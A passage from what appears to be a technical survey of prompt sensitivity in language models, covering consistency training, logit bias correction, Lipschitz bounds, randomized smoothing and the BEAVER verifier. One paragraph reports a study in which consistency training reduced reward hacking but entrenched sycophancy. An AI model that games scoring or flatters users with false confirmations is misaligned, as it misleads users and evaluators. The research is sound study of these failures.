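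Hu and colleagues' study of Qwen3-32B is perhaps the closest work. They took the difference between the hidden states of the original and reworded prompts, and split its change between two layers into a part parallel to the initial difference and a part perpendicular to it. When a rewording led to a wrong answer, most of the additional growth in the difference was perpendicular. Replacing the direction of the perpendicular part with one from another example, while keeping its length, could change the model's behaviour. The readout formula predicts such an effect, but the effect would also occur in a model without entanglement. Hu and colleagues didn't vary the overlap between features, and they measured answers and the correct option's lead rather than a divergence.

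*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) tested on 12 models whether adding solved examples to a prompt hurts performance by distorting the model's representations. If so, the models whose representations shifted more should have done worse, but the correlation was a weak +0.20. Depending on the model, between 14% and 79% of the shift occurred because the prompt was longer, and random text caused this part of the shift too. The rest depended on the content of the examples and tended to be larger in models that benefited from them. A large change in the hidden state can therefore be a sign that the model is using the prompt.

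Maloyan reports that models become more robust to rewording when they are trained to place the hidden states of similar inputs close together. This training may not change the overlap between features, so the result doesn't settle whether entangled representations cause large shifts.

A direct test would give the same perturbed prompts to language models that are equally accurate but differ in how much their features overlap, and compare their JSDs under teacher forcing with a null baseline. This is difficult because the features inside a language model are mostly unknown. One way round this would be to copy Stevinson and colleagues' design and put an adjustable bottleneck before the output layer of a small language model, where the directions for the tokens are known. A narrower bottleneck would probably also make the model less accurate, so the comparison would have to control for accuracy.

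*Perturbation* (2026) describes a way to detect shared representations without identifying the features first. The method trains a language model on a single altered example, such as "glam" in place of "duck" in a sentence about quacking, and measures where else "glam" becomes more likely. If it also becomes more likely in sentences about duck as a food, the model probably uses shared representations for the two senses. The method can't measure prompt sensitivity by itself because it changes the model's weights, not the prompts. But it could show whether small prompt edits shift the output most in contexts that share representations.

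## Training models to shift less

Training can make a model's outputs steadier even when the cause of the shifts is unknown. One approach adds a penalty to the training loss when a prompt and its variant produce different output distributions. Another measures how small prompt changes affect the network's activations and corrects for the average effect. Researchers usually compare both with the simpler method of training on many wordings of each task without a penalty.

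### Penalising the divergence

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, use a penalty of this kind for yes/no questions about chest X-rays. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions over "yes" and "no" for a question and its paraphrase, and $y$ is the correct answer, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)\big] + \lambda\big[-\log P(y) - \log Q(y)\big]$$

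The first term pulls the two distributions together, and the second rewards the correct answer. The first is zero whenever the distributions match, even if both favour the wrong answer.

When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained with the first term alone, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. The divergence was close to zero, but accuracy fell to chance.

A penalty can do damage well before this point. Suppose the training data pairs "Is this medicine safe for children?" with "Is this medicine unsafe for children?" by mistake. The correct answers are opposite, and the second term rewards the right one for each prompt. The probabilities that minimise the loss for this pair depend on $\lambda$:

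| Weight on accuracy, $\lambda$ | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 |

As the penalty becomes stronger relative to the accuracy term, the model increasingly ignores the difference between "safe" and "unsafe".

The same difference in wording can matter in one pair of prompts and not in another. In MedGemma-4B, Google's medical model for images and text, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a feature that was active for questions about whether a condition is present and inactive for requests to rule it out. In one case, this feature contributed to a change in the model's answer between two paraphrases that should have received the same answer. But the distinction is necessary for other prompts, because "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" have opposite answers.

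With $\lambda = 1$, the combined loss worked much better than the penalty alone. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma on 500 pairs of questions using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. On 158 test questions, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and the average change in the log-odds of "yes" fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, which could be chance. On X-rays from a Spanish dataset not used in training, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. All the questions in this second test asked whether a condition was present, so it doesn't measure whether the model still handles "rule out" correctly.

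### Agreement on a wrong answer

The accuracy term requires correct answers, which are often unavailable. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) replace them with a majority vote. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct each question in 4 to 15 formats and trained it towards the answer most formats produced. Two further terms, based on JSD and KL, pulled the model's output distributions for formats where it was less confident towards those where it was more confident. Across 11 datasets, the chance that two formats gave the same answer rose by 11.6 percentage points, and the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 8.9 points.

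The divergence terms contributed little. Training only on the majority answer raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. An older method that penalises divergence between pairs of formats, without a majority target, lowered agreement by 0.4 points.

A majority vote also reinforces mistakes the model makes under most formats. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

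Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found a similar problem with undesirable behaviour. They applied seven consistency training methods to 108 models that had been fine-tuned to misbehave in specific ways. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored), but tended to increase sycophancy, such as confirming a user's wrong arithmetic. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. They suggest that pressure for outputs to agree weakens behaviour that varies between prompts and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. This can't be the whole explanation, since much of the reduction in reward hacking also occurred when models were fine-tuned on their own outputs without selecting for consistency.

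### Wordings and tasks absent from training

Sadrieh tests more directly whether a penalty reduces divergence on new prompts. Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets, each with several templates, and tested them on 11 datasets with different tasks and templates. The table compares training with PPCL, which adds a JSD penalty to the ordinary loss, to training on the same kind of batches without the penalty. The values are JSDs for the first token of the response, and "familiar" means new questions in templates used for training.

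| Model | Familiar, no penalty | Familiar, penalty | New tasks, no penalty | New tasks, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0257 | 0.0242 | 0.0814 | 0.0879 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0250 | 0.0206 | 0.0580 | 0.0617 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0295 | 0.0357 | 0.0795 | 0.1016 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0628 | 0.0556 | 0.0700 | 0.0690 |

In both Llama models, the penalty reduced divergence on familiar templates but increased it on new tasks. Only Qwen3-8B had lower divergence in both tests, and the difference on new tasks was tiny.

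Using several templates instead of one had a larger effect. On familiar templates, it cut Llama-3.2-1B's divergence from 0.109 to 0.026. On new tasks, divergence fell in three of the four models but rose in Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.070 to 0.081.

Different wordings of a question can also push the same parameter in opposite directions during training. Sadrieh found such conflicts in 57% of Llama-3.2-1B's parameters. For each parameter, Prompt-TIES averages only the changes that go in the direction most wordings push it. This roughly halved the variance of a question's score across wordings in the two smaller models, from 0.119 to 0.067 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.111 to 0.056 in Qwen3-0.6B. It gave no consistent advantage in the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA.

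Prompt-TIES halved the variance in the models' scores but hardly changed how much their first-token distributions shifted. On new tasks, Llama-3.2-1B's JSD was 0.081 without Prompt-TIES and 0.083 with it, while Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 0.080 to 0.075.

Fine-tuning on the task itself may explain much of the benefit of training on perturbed prompts. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) measured the share of performance that code models lost under perturbations. The average loss was 78.2% before fine-tuning, 12.8% after fine-tuning on clean data and 8.2% after fine-tuning on perturbed data. The models fine-tuned on clean data did best on clean tests.

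Hejabi and colleagues found better transfer than Sadrieh did. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement between formats rose in 64 of 80 combinations, by 7.5 points on average. It also rose on formats left out of training. But both studies used only templates written by people, and neither tested whether training on templates makes a model more robust to typos or substituted words.

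### Aligning the hidden states

Training can bring the hidden states for equivalent prompts closer together instead of comparing outputs. Sadrieh tested CoIN, a method that trains a model to make the hidden states for two wordings of one question more similar than those for different questions. The original version compares the states after the model has processed the correct answer. In the two small models, this version had little effect on the states at the end of the prompt, where the model begins its response.

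Sadrieh then applied the same objective at the end of the prompt. The hidden states separated by question as intended, but neither accuracy nor the variance across wordings improved. This fits Hu and colleagues' evidence that the distance between hidden states doesn't determine the effect on the answer.

### Subtracting the average shift

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, correct the network's internal values directly. They start from a module $M$, which can be any part of the network that turns a vector into a number, such as the calculation of one logit. If a random perturbation changes the module's input from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the average change in its output is

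$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[M(x+\delta) - M(x)\big]$$

Zhou and colleagues call this the perturbation-induced bias. It can differ from zero even when the changes to the input average to zero, because networks are nonlinear. For example, a module that returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise will output 0 when its input is 0. If perturbations change that input to 1 or −1 with equal probability, the output becomes 1 or 0, so the average output rises to 0.5.

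A bound shows why the bias matters. If it is at most $C$ in size, and the variance of the change is at most $V$, then for any one prompt the output changes by less than

$$C + \sqrt{V/\phi}$$

with probability at least $1-\phi$. With a bias of 2, a variance of 0.04 and $\phi = 0.05$, the limit is 2.89. Removing the bias would lower it to 0.89.

The correction replaces $M(x)$ with $M(x) - b$. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 1.5 logits on a clean prompt, and perturbations lower the lead by 2 on average, to −0.5. Subtracting $b = -2$ restores the average lead on perturbed prompts to 1.5, so the typical answer is "yes" again.

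The same correction applies to clean prompts, raising the lead from 1.5 to 3.5. The gap between clean and perturbed prompts is still 2, so a constant correction can restore the right answer without making the logits more stable. It can also create new errors. If the correct answer to another question is "no" and the clean lead is −1, the correction raises the lead to 1 and changes the answer to "yes".

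Zhou and colleagues therefore also let the correction depend on the input. For each perturbed training prompt, they record the hidden state that feeds the output layer and the change in each logit relative to the clean prompt. Ridge regression then finds weights $W$ that predict the changes from the hidden states:

$$\min_W \|\Psi W - F\|^2 + \eta\|W\|^2$$

The rows of $\Psi$ contain the hidden states, $F$ contains the changes, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the second term keeps the weights small. The formula has a direct solution, so the method needs no gradient-based training. It requires clean versions of the prompts but does not require correct answers. Because the correction is linear, it can be merged into the output layer without slowing the model down. The correction makes the logits more stable only if it affects perturbed prompts differently from clean ones.

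### Gains and failures

Zhou and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B on classification tasks from the Natural Instructions collection. They selected tasks on which a model had at least 70% balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the possible answers) and lost more than one point under perturbation. Each task had 200 examples with 200 perturbations of each type. Format perturbations changed numbering and separators, while text perturbations added typos, markup or invisible characters. They used half of the data to fit the correction.

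| Model | Perturbation | Accuracy lost | Share of loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo | Format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen | Format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama | Text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo | Text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen | Text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The losses and the changes on clean prompts are percentages of each model's accuracy on clean prompts, averaged over tasks. Llama's low recovery for format perturbations is mostly due to one task, on which the perturbations lowered accuracy only slightly and the correction lowered it by more than they had. The median recovery over Llama's six tasks is about 64%.

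Text corrections lowered Llama's and Olmo's performance on clean prompts much more than format corrections did. In the worst case, a question-answering task, the correction regained 2.3 of the 23.2 points that Llama lost to text perturbations, but lowered its performance on clean prompts by 36.3 points. An additional penalty can keep the correction small on clean prompts, but the penalty's best setting varied between tasks. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how often users' prompts contain such perturbations.

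A constant correction helps when perturbations move most leads the same way. If they lower the leads of "yes" questions and raise those of "no" questions, any constant that helps one group harms the other. If they move both groups away from the tie, the answers become more secure and need no correction. Zhou and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model, task and perturbation type, and found a constant that improved both accuracy and their bound in only seven.

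The input-dependent correction is more flexible but can also fail. It lowered Llama's accuracy on perturbed prompts in nine of a wider set of 24 tasks with format perturbations. In five of those nine, the perturbations had raised accuracy before the correction.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the method works best when a task's hidden states vary in only a few directions, as they did in their experiments. They tested the format corrections on new formats and the text corrections on new text perturbations of the same kinds. They did not test whether a correction fitted to formats also helps with typos.

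For longer responses, the correction targeted hidden states in a middle or early layer instead of the logits. Text perturbations lowered Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 34.3 points, and a correction at layer 8 recovered 69% of the loss. At layer 32, the same kind of correction worsened results on all four tasks tested.

### A certificate for random perturbations

The same statistics can provide a certificate, a proved bound on how often random perturbations lead to wrong answers. Let $\rho$ be the correct answer's lead on a clean prompt, rescaled to measure the distance to a tie. If perturbations change this lead by $\mu$ on average, with variance $\nu$, the answer stays correct with probability at least $1-\phi$ whenever

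$$\rho > -\mu + \sqrt{\nu/\phi}$$

With an average change of −0.4, a variance of 0.09 and $\phi = 0.05$, the lead must exceed 1.74. If a correction removes the average change, a lead of 1.34 is enough.

This version uses Chebyshev's inequality. Another uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of possible changes, say from $-c$ to $c$. In the simplest case, the Hoeffding version replaces the square root with $c\sqrt{2\ln(1/\phi)}$, which is $2.45c$ at $\phi = 0.05$. But no change can be more than $2c$ below the average, so the Hoeffding version certifies only examples that no change in the range could flip. This helps explain why it certified few or no examples for most tasks.

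To extend the guarantee to new examples, Zhou and colleagues count how many examples in a random sample pass the test. If $s$ of $m$ pass, then with confidence $1-\psi$, the probability of a correct answer to a new example under a random perturbation is at least

$$(1-\phi)\max\left\{0,\; \frac{s}{m} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\psi)}{2m}}\right\}$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 examples pass, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are both 0.05. The square root is $\sqrt{\ln(40)/2000}$, or about 0.043. Subtracting it from 0.9 leaves 0.857, and multiplying by 0.95 gives a lower bound of about 0.81.

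The guarantees in the experiments were much weaker. With $\phi = 0.1$ and the Chebyshev version, the correction raised the average lower bound under format perturbations from 2% to 38% for Qwen and from 0.4% to 8% for Llama. The bounds are low partly because the samples were small. The reported values correspond to 70 examples per task, and with that many the bound can't exceed 75% even if every example passes. Actual accuracy was often far higher than the guarantee. On one task, Qwen answered all the perturbed prompts correctly, but the bound was 70%.

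The certificate guarantees a correct answer but not a small divergence between output distributions. If the probability of a correct "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, greedy decoding still gives the correct answer, although the total variation distance is 0.40. A model that gives the same wrong answer under every perturbation is stable but can't receive the certificate.

The certificate also covers only perturbations drawn at random from the distribution used to calculate it, not the worst possible edit. If 5% of random typos change an answer, someone who tries 100 of them will find about five that do.

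## Proving bounds on how far a model's outputs can move

A proof of robustness has to cover every prompt in a neighbourhood, including those that nobody has tried. For a prompt $x$, the theorem that researchers want is

$$D\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\; p(\cdot \mid x')\big) \le c \quad \text{for every } x' \in B_\epsilon(x)$$

where $D$ is a divergence and $c$ is small enough to be useful. If $D$ is total variation and $c$ is 0.05, no edit in the neighbourhood can change the probability of any event by more than five percentage points. The certificate of Zhou and colleagues doesn't provide this.

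Testing a sample of prompts can't prove a bound on how far a model's outputs can move. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about neural networks in general. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines sensitivity as the mean divergence over random perturbations, but this can't prove a bound either, because the worst case in the neighbourhood can far exceed the mean.

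Testing can prove a bound only if it covers every prompt in the neighbourhood. For a 20-token prompt, about two million runs would cover every single-token edit and show whether the bound holds for the next-token distribution. But if each of 20 words has five synonyms, there are $6^{20}$ versions of the prompt, or about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$, so a practical proof has to deal with many prompts at once.

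General-purpose verifiers prove such bounds by turning the network and the allowed perturbations into a system of constraints, which a solver searches for a violation. Brau and colleagues explain that a complete search is NP-complete even for simple networks, so the computation required can grow exponentially with network size. According to Maloyan, such solvers still work only for small networks, as does abstract interpretation, which tracks ranges of possible values through the layers. Researchers who want guarantees for language models therefore design models with built-in limits, average the output over altered prompts, or restrict the proof to one prompt.

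### Multiplying the bounds of layers

A function $f$ has a Lipschitz bound $K$ if

$$\|f(a) - f(b)\| \le K\,\|a - b\|$$

for all inputs $a$ and $b$. The smallest such $K$ is its Lipschitz constant. If a researcher knows $K$ for the whole path from the prompt's embeddings to the logits, the distance between two prompts' embeddings limits how far the logits can move.

In the last step, from logits to probabilities, total variation is already bounded by $\tanh(d/2)$, where $d$ is the largest change in any logit. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves a similar bound, that total variation is at most a quarter of the largest change in the difference between two logits. According to *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025), the probabilities also move at most half as far as the logits in any of the usual norms.

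For a chain of layers, the simplest bound is the product of the layers' constants. If one layer magnifies distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they magnify them by at most 6. The product is often far too high, because the layers may not magnify the same differences. Suppose one layer doubles the first number in a hidden state and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the true constant is 1 because the two layers together leave the state unchanged.

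Transformers make this worse because each block adds its output to its input. Even if a block has a constant of 1, the sum can double a distance, and 24 such blocks have a bound of $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, use a weighted average instead:

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{block}(x)$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. This average has a constant of at most 1 if the block does.

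### Why attention is hard to bound

Standard self-attention has no Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. The reason is that it multiplies hidden states together to decide how much weight each token gets. Suppose that each hidden state is a single number, and a token with state $x$ attends to two tokens with states $a$ and $-a$. If the head uses the states directly as queries, keys and values, the attention scores are $ax$ and $-ax$, and the output is

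$$a \tanh(ax)$$

Near $x = 0$, this function has a slope of $a^2$. If $a$ is 10, moving $x$ from 0 to 0.01 moves the output by about 1, which is 100 times as far. If $a$ is 100, the slope is 10,000. The slope exceeds any constant a researcher proposes if $a$ is large enough.

Most models normalise the states before attention, which limits their size. But normalisation divides a state by its spread, so it greatly magnifies small differences when the spread is close to zero. A small constant in the denominator limits this magnification, but with the common value of $10^{-5}$ it can still reach a factor of about 316. In a model with 12 blocks and two normalisation steps in each, these steps alone could contribute a factor of $316^{24}$, or about $10^{60}$, to the bound.

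Several designs replace the troublesome parts. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, describes a form of attention based on the distance between vectors instead of their dot product. Its bound depends on the length of the prompt but not on the size of the states. LipsFormer (2023) also replaces normalisation and weights the residual connections, but it doesn't constrain the weight matrices during training. Newhouse and colleagues remove normalisation and divide the attention scores by the dimension $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt{d}$. With a further scaling factor, this gives attention a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, as long as the norms of the states don't exceed 1.

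### The price of a small Lipschitz bound

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers while capping the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. A small model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2, where accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's top choice is the actual next token. The results for a 145-million-parameter model on internet text were less encouraging.

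| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$ and train the model on four times as much text. Total variation can't exceed 1, so a bound this large doesn't rule out any change that a real edit might cause. It also doesn't show that the model is fragile. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that their bounds are loose, because the largest value inside the model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

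Even a bound of 10 is too weak for a useful guarantee about changes in wording. Newhouse and colleagues measure distances by the root mean square of a vector's entries and cap this at 1 for embeddings. Replacing a token can therefore move its embedding by up to 2, so the bound allows the logits to move by up to 20. Logit changes of at most 2 are enough to produce a total variation of 0.76. Perturbations in image recognition can be arbitrarily small, but the smallest edit to a prompt replaces a whole token, and the embeddings of two tokens may be far apart.

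A small bound is also easy to obtain without improving the model. Dividing all the logits by 10 lowers the bound by a factor of 10, but this is equivalent to raising the temperature to 10, which makes the leading tokens almost equally likely. A Lipschitz bound is therefore informative only alongside the model's accuracy and confidence.

There is some evidence that enforcing a bound makes a network more robust in practice. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with 7,618.8. The first classifier's accuracy fell more slowly as attacks grew stronger.

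### Transformers with built-in limits

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, asked which functions a transformer can represent if its structure guarantees a Lipschitz bound. Their version of the MLP is

$$F(x) = x - \tau W^\top \sigma(Wx + b)$$

where $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. This is a downhill step on a convex function, and such a step never moves two points further apart if it is short enough, here if $\tau \le 2/\|W\|^2$. They build attention in the same way. For a fixed context, the whole model then has a constant of at most 1 with respect to the token it is processing. It also has a finite constant with respect to the context.

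Furuya and colleagues prove that such transformers can approximate any function that obeys the same kind of limits, however many tokens the context contains. The theorem doesn't show whether a good language model is among those functions, and the researchers didn't train a language model. A prompt edit also mostly changes the context, and the constant for context changes can be much larger than 1.

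Their measure of distance between contexts treats a context as a distribution over tokens, so replacing one of $n$ tokens with another at distance $r$ moves the context by at most $r/n$. If the constant for the context is $C$, the output moves by at most $Cr/n$. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, replacing a single "not" could then hardly affect the answer unless $C$ is in the hundreds or thousands. A model that has to follow instructions needs to be sensitive to some single words, so a small constant isn't always desirable.

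Bounds of this kind have scaled much further in image classifiers. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports certified classifiers with a billion parameters, with results still improving with size. These classifiers mix information between positions by shifting it across the image, rather than using attention or ordinary convolutions. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. For existing language models, *BlockCert* (2025) assumes that every block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 because it can't yet prove this. It does certify bounds for some of the MLPs in TinyLlama, but only over limited ranges of inputs.

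### Exact answers for a single attention head

Ataei shows that some questions about attention have exact answers. Take one attention head, and let $s_j$ be the score of token $j$ and $h_j$ the value that the head reads from it along some direction of interest. The head's output in that direction is a weighted average, and it is at least $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) \ge 0$$

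Each term in this sum depends on only one token if the query (the token at the position where the head computes its output) is fixed. A program can then choose the worst alternative for each token separately and raise $\lambda$ until the sum can no longer reach zero. If the query has alternatives too, the program repeats the calculation for each one. For 20 tokens with six candidates each, the program computes fewer than 700 scores per value of $\lambda$ instead of checking all $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ combinations.

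The problem becomes NP-hard, even with only two tokens, when the query and another token can both vary continuously within boxes. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get within 1/200 of the output's range, even when the score between the two tokens can vary by only 1 or 2 units. The difficulty comes from multiplying two varying states, not from the softmax function.

Exact answers for listed words apply directly only to the first layer. In later layers, each token's state depends on all the earlier tokens, so a program can no longer choose alternatives for one position at a time. For continuous changes, Ataei therefore uses approximate certificates. On every head of GPT-2 small, these were tighter, typically by a factor of 4 to 20, than those from CROWN, a standard method that bounds each operation in turn. Methods like CROWN add up the worst cases of separate operations, even though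 no single input may produce all of them. Multiplying layer constants gives a loose bound for a similar reason. Ataei's certificates cover one head at a time and don't yet give a bound for the whole model.

### Averaging over masked prompts

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network. It replaces the model's output with the average of its outputs on many randomly altered copies of the input. A small edit can't change the mixture of copies by much, so it can't move the average much either, even if it changes the output for any one copy.

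Suppose a program masks each word of a prompt independently with probability 0.9 and gives the result to a language model. Let $\bar P_x$ be the distribution of the model's responses to prompt $x$ over all the random masks. Take two prompts of equal length, $x$ and $x'$, that differ in $r$ words, and apply the same random mask to both. With probability $0.9^r$, the mask hides every word that differs, which makes the two masked prompts identical. The total variation distance between the two distributions of masked prompts is therefore at most $1 - 0.9^r$.

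The data-processing inequality extends this to the responses. It states that applying the same process to draws from two distributions, even a random process, can't increase the total variation between them. Here the process is the language model, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(\bar P_x, \bar P_{x'}) \le 1 - 0.9^r$$

This bound has the form of the theorem at the start of the section. It covers every way of changing $r$ words and holds with certainty for any response length, temperature and model size. The same limit applies to JSD in bits, so for one-token answers the averaged model's $R_{stab}$ is at least 0.90 if the neighbourhood allows one changed word. KL has no such limit, because some masked copies can occur under one prompt but not the other.

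The guarantee is expensive because the masks hide most of the prompt:

| Chance of masking a word | Limit for one changed word | Limit for three changed words | Words left of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

With a masking probability of 0.9, only one copy in a thousand of the prompt "Is this medicine safe for children? Answer yes or no." shows all three of the words "medicine", "safe" and "children". If replacing "safe" with "unsafe" changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no", the averaged model's output can still shift by at most 0.10, so it can't be confidently right about both questions. Every masking rate has this trade-off, because the neighbourhood is defined by how many words change, regardless of their meaning.

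Drawing one response from the averaged model takes only one run on one masked copy, and the bound still applies. But estimating the averaged probabilities or finding the most likely answer takes many runs. The bound applies only to the averaged model, so it gives no information about how the original model responds to the full prompt.

### From masked words to certified labels

Most work on smoothing certifies a classification. If "yes" has an averaged probability of $p$ on a yes/no question, it remains the more likely answer as long as

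$$p - (1 - 0.9^r) > 0.5$$

Suppose the model answers "yes" for 970 of 1,000 masked copies. From this sample, we can be 95% confident that the true probability of "yes" is at least about 0.96, and therefore that the answer stays the same under any change of up to five words. This certificate still allows the probability of "yes" to fall as low as 0.55 after five changed words.

CluCERT, by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, makes the altered copies easier to read. Their method keeps $s$ of the $n$ words and replaces the others with words of similar meaning instead of masks. If $d$ words of the prompt change, the stated limit on the change in each class's averaged probability is

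$$\gamma\left(1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}\right)$$

The fraction is the probability that none of the changed words is among those kept, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, represents how well the replacements preserve meaning. If $\gamma = 1$ and two of 20 words are kept, the limit is 0.10 for one changed word and 0.28 for three, almost the same as with independent masks. To reduce the number of runs, Wang and colleagues first cut the input to its most informative words. They then group the altered copies by meaning and count only those in the largest group. They report larger certified neighbourhoods and less computation than earlier methods on several tasks, including mathematical word problems.

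These additions make the guarantee harder to interpret. Unlike a mask, a synonym depends on the word it replaces. "Safe" might become "harmless" while "unsafe" becomes "dangerous", so the copies can differ even when neither original word is kept. The simple masking argument then no longer applies, and the certificate depends on whether $\gamma$ accounts for the difference. A $\gamma$ below 1 also tightens the limit, so setting it too low would give a stronger guarantee than is justified. The certified number of edits applies to the shortened input, and an edit to the full prompt could change which words the first step keeps.

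Masks also work badly when an edit adds or removes a word, because every later word shifts position. Deleting words instead avoids this problem. Suppose $x'$ is $x$ with one extra word, and a program deletes each word with probability 0.9. If it deletes the extra word, what is left has the same distribution as for $x$. With this deletion rate fixed, the bound $1 - 0.9^r$ therefore covers any combination of $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions.

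*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the deletion rate depend on the length of the text, since long texts usually stay recognisable after losing a larger share of their words. An insertion then changes the rate as well as the text, so the bound is more complicated because it must account for both. On four language tasks, the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only about five more edits, because each further edit multiplies the number of texts by several million.

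CluCERT and AdaptDel both certify that a label stays the same, so they don't cover open-ended responses. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that if every different sentence counts as its own class, hardly any two responses agree and there is no majority to certify. They have another model sort the responses into classes, such as harmful and harmless, or group those with the same meaning. Smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input, and their analysis suggests that 100 to 1,000 times fewer can be enough with little loss. Their experiments add noise to images and leave the text unchanged. Sorting is needed only to certify a majority answer, so the total variation bound from masking applies to whole sentences without it.

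### Sound intervals for one prompt

The verifier *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) works with the original model and the full prompt. It computes an interval that is certain to contain the probability that the response has some property, such as being free of toxic language. The user supplies a program that checks whether a complete response has the property.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses to bound the probability that a response has a given property. The bounds start at 0 and 1. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved sequence. If the sequence is unfinished, one run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. If it is a complete response, the checking program determines whether it has the property. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses found so far to have the property, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total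 probability of those found to lack it.

Suppose the property is that the answer to the medicine question isn't "Yes". The first run gives "No" a probability of 0.70, "Yes" 0.25 and all other tokens together 0.05. Two more runs show that the response ends after "No" with probability 0.90 and after "Yes" with probability 0.80. The complete response "No" therefore has probability 0.63 and "Yes" has 0.20, so the probability that the property holds is between 0.63 and 0.80. The remaining 0.17 belongs to responses that BEAVER hasn't resolved. BEAVER can stop at any point and still give a valid interval.

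Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always expanding the most probable sequence takes the fewest model runs to resolve every sequence whose probability is above a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.001, fewer than 1,000 sequences of any given length can exceed it, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. This makes the search manageable for short responses, but the many sequences below the tolerance can still have a large total probability.

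The experiments tested five open models with up to 70 billion parameters for leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The baseline for comparison was to draw random responses and add up the probabilities of the distinct ones, which also gives valid intervals. The table shows the average interval for the probability of a non-toxic response. A prompt is undecided if its interval doesn't show whether this probability is above or below 0.9.

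| Model | BEAVER | Random responses | Undecided, BEAVER | Undecided, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.68 to 0.91 | 0.65 to 1.00 | 104 | 158 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.03 to 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.95 | 18 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00 to 0.39 | 0.00 to 0.98 | 38 | 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.57 to 0.79 | 0.55 to 1.00 | 133 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.02 to 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.97 | 20 | 266 |

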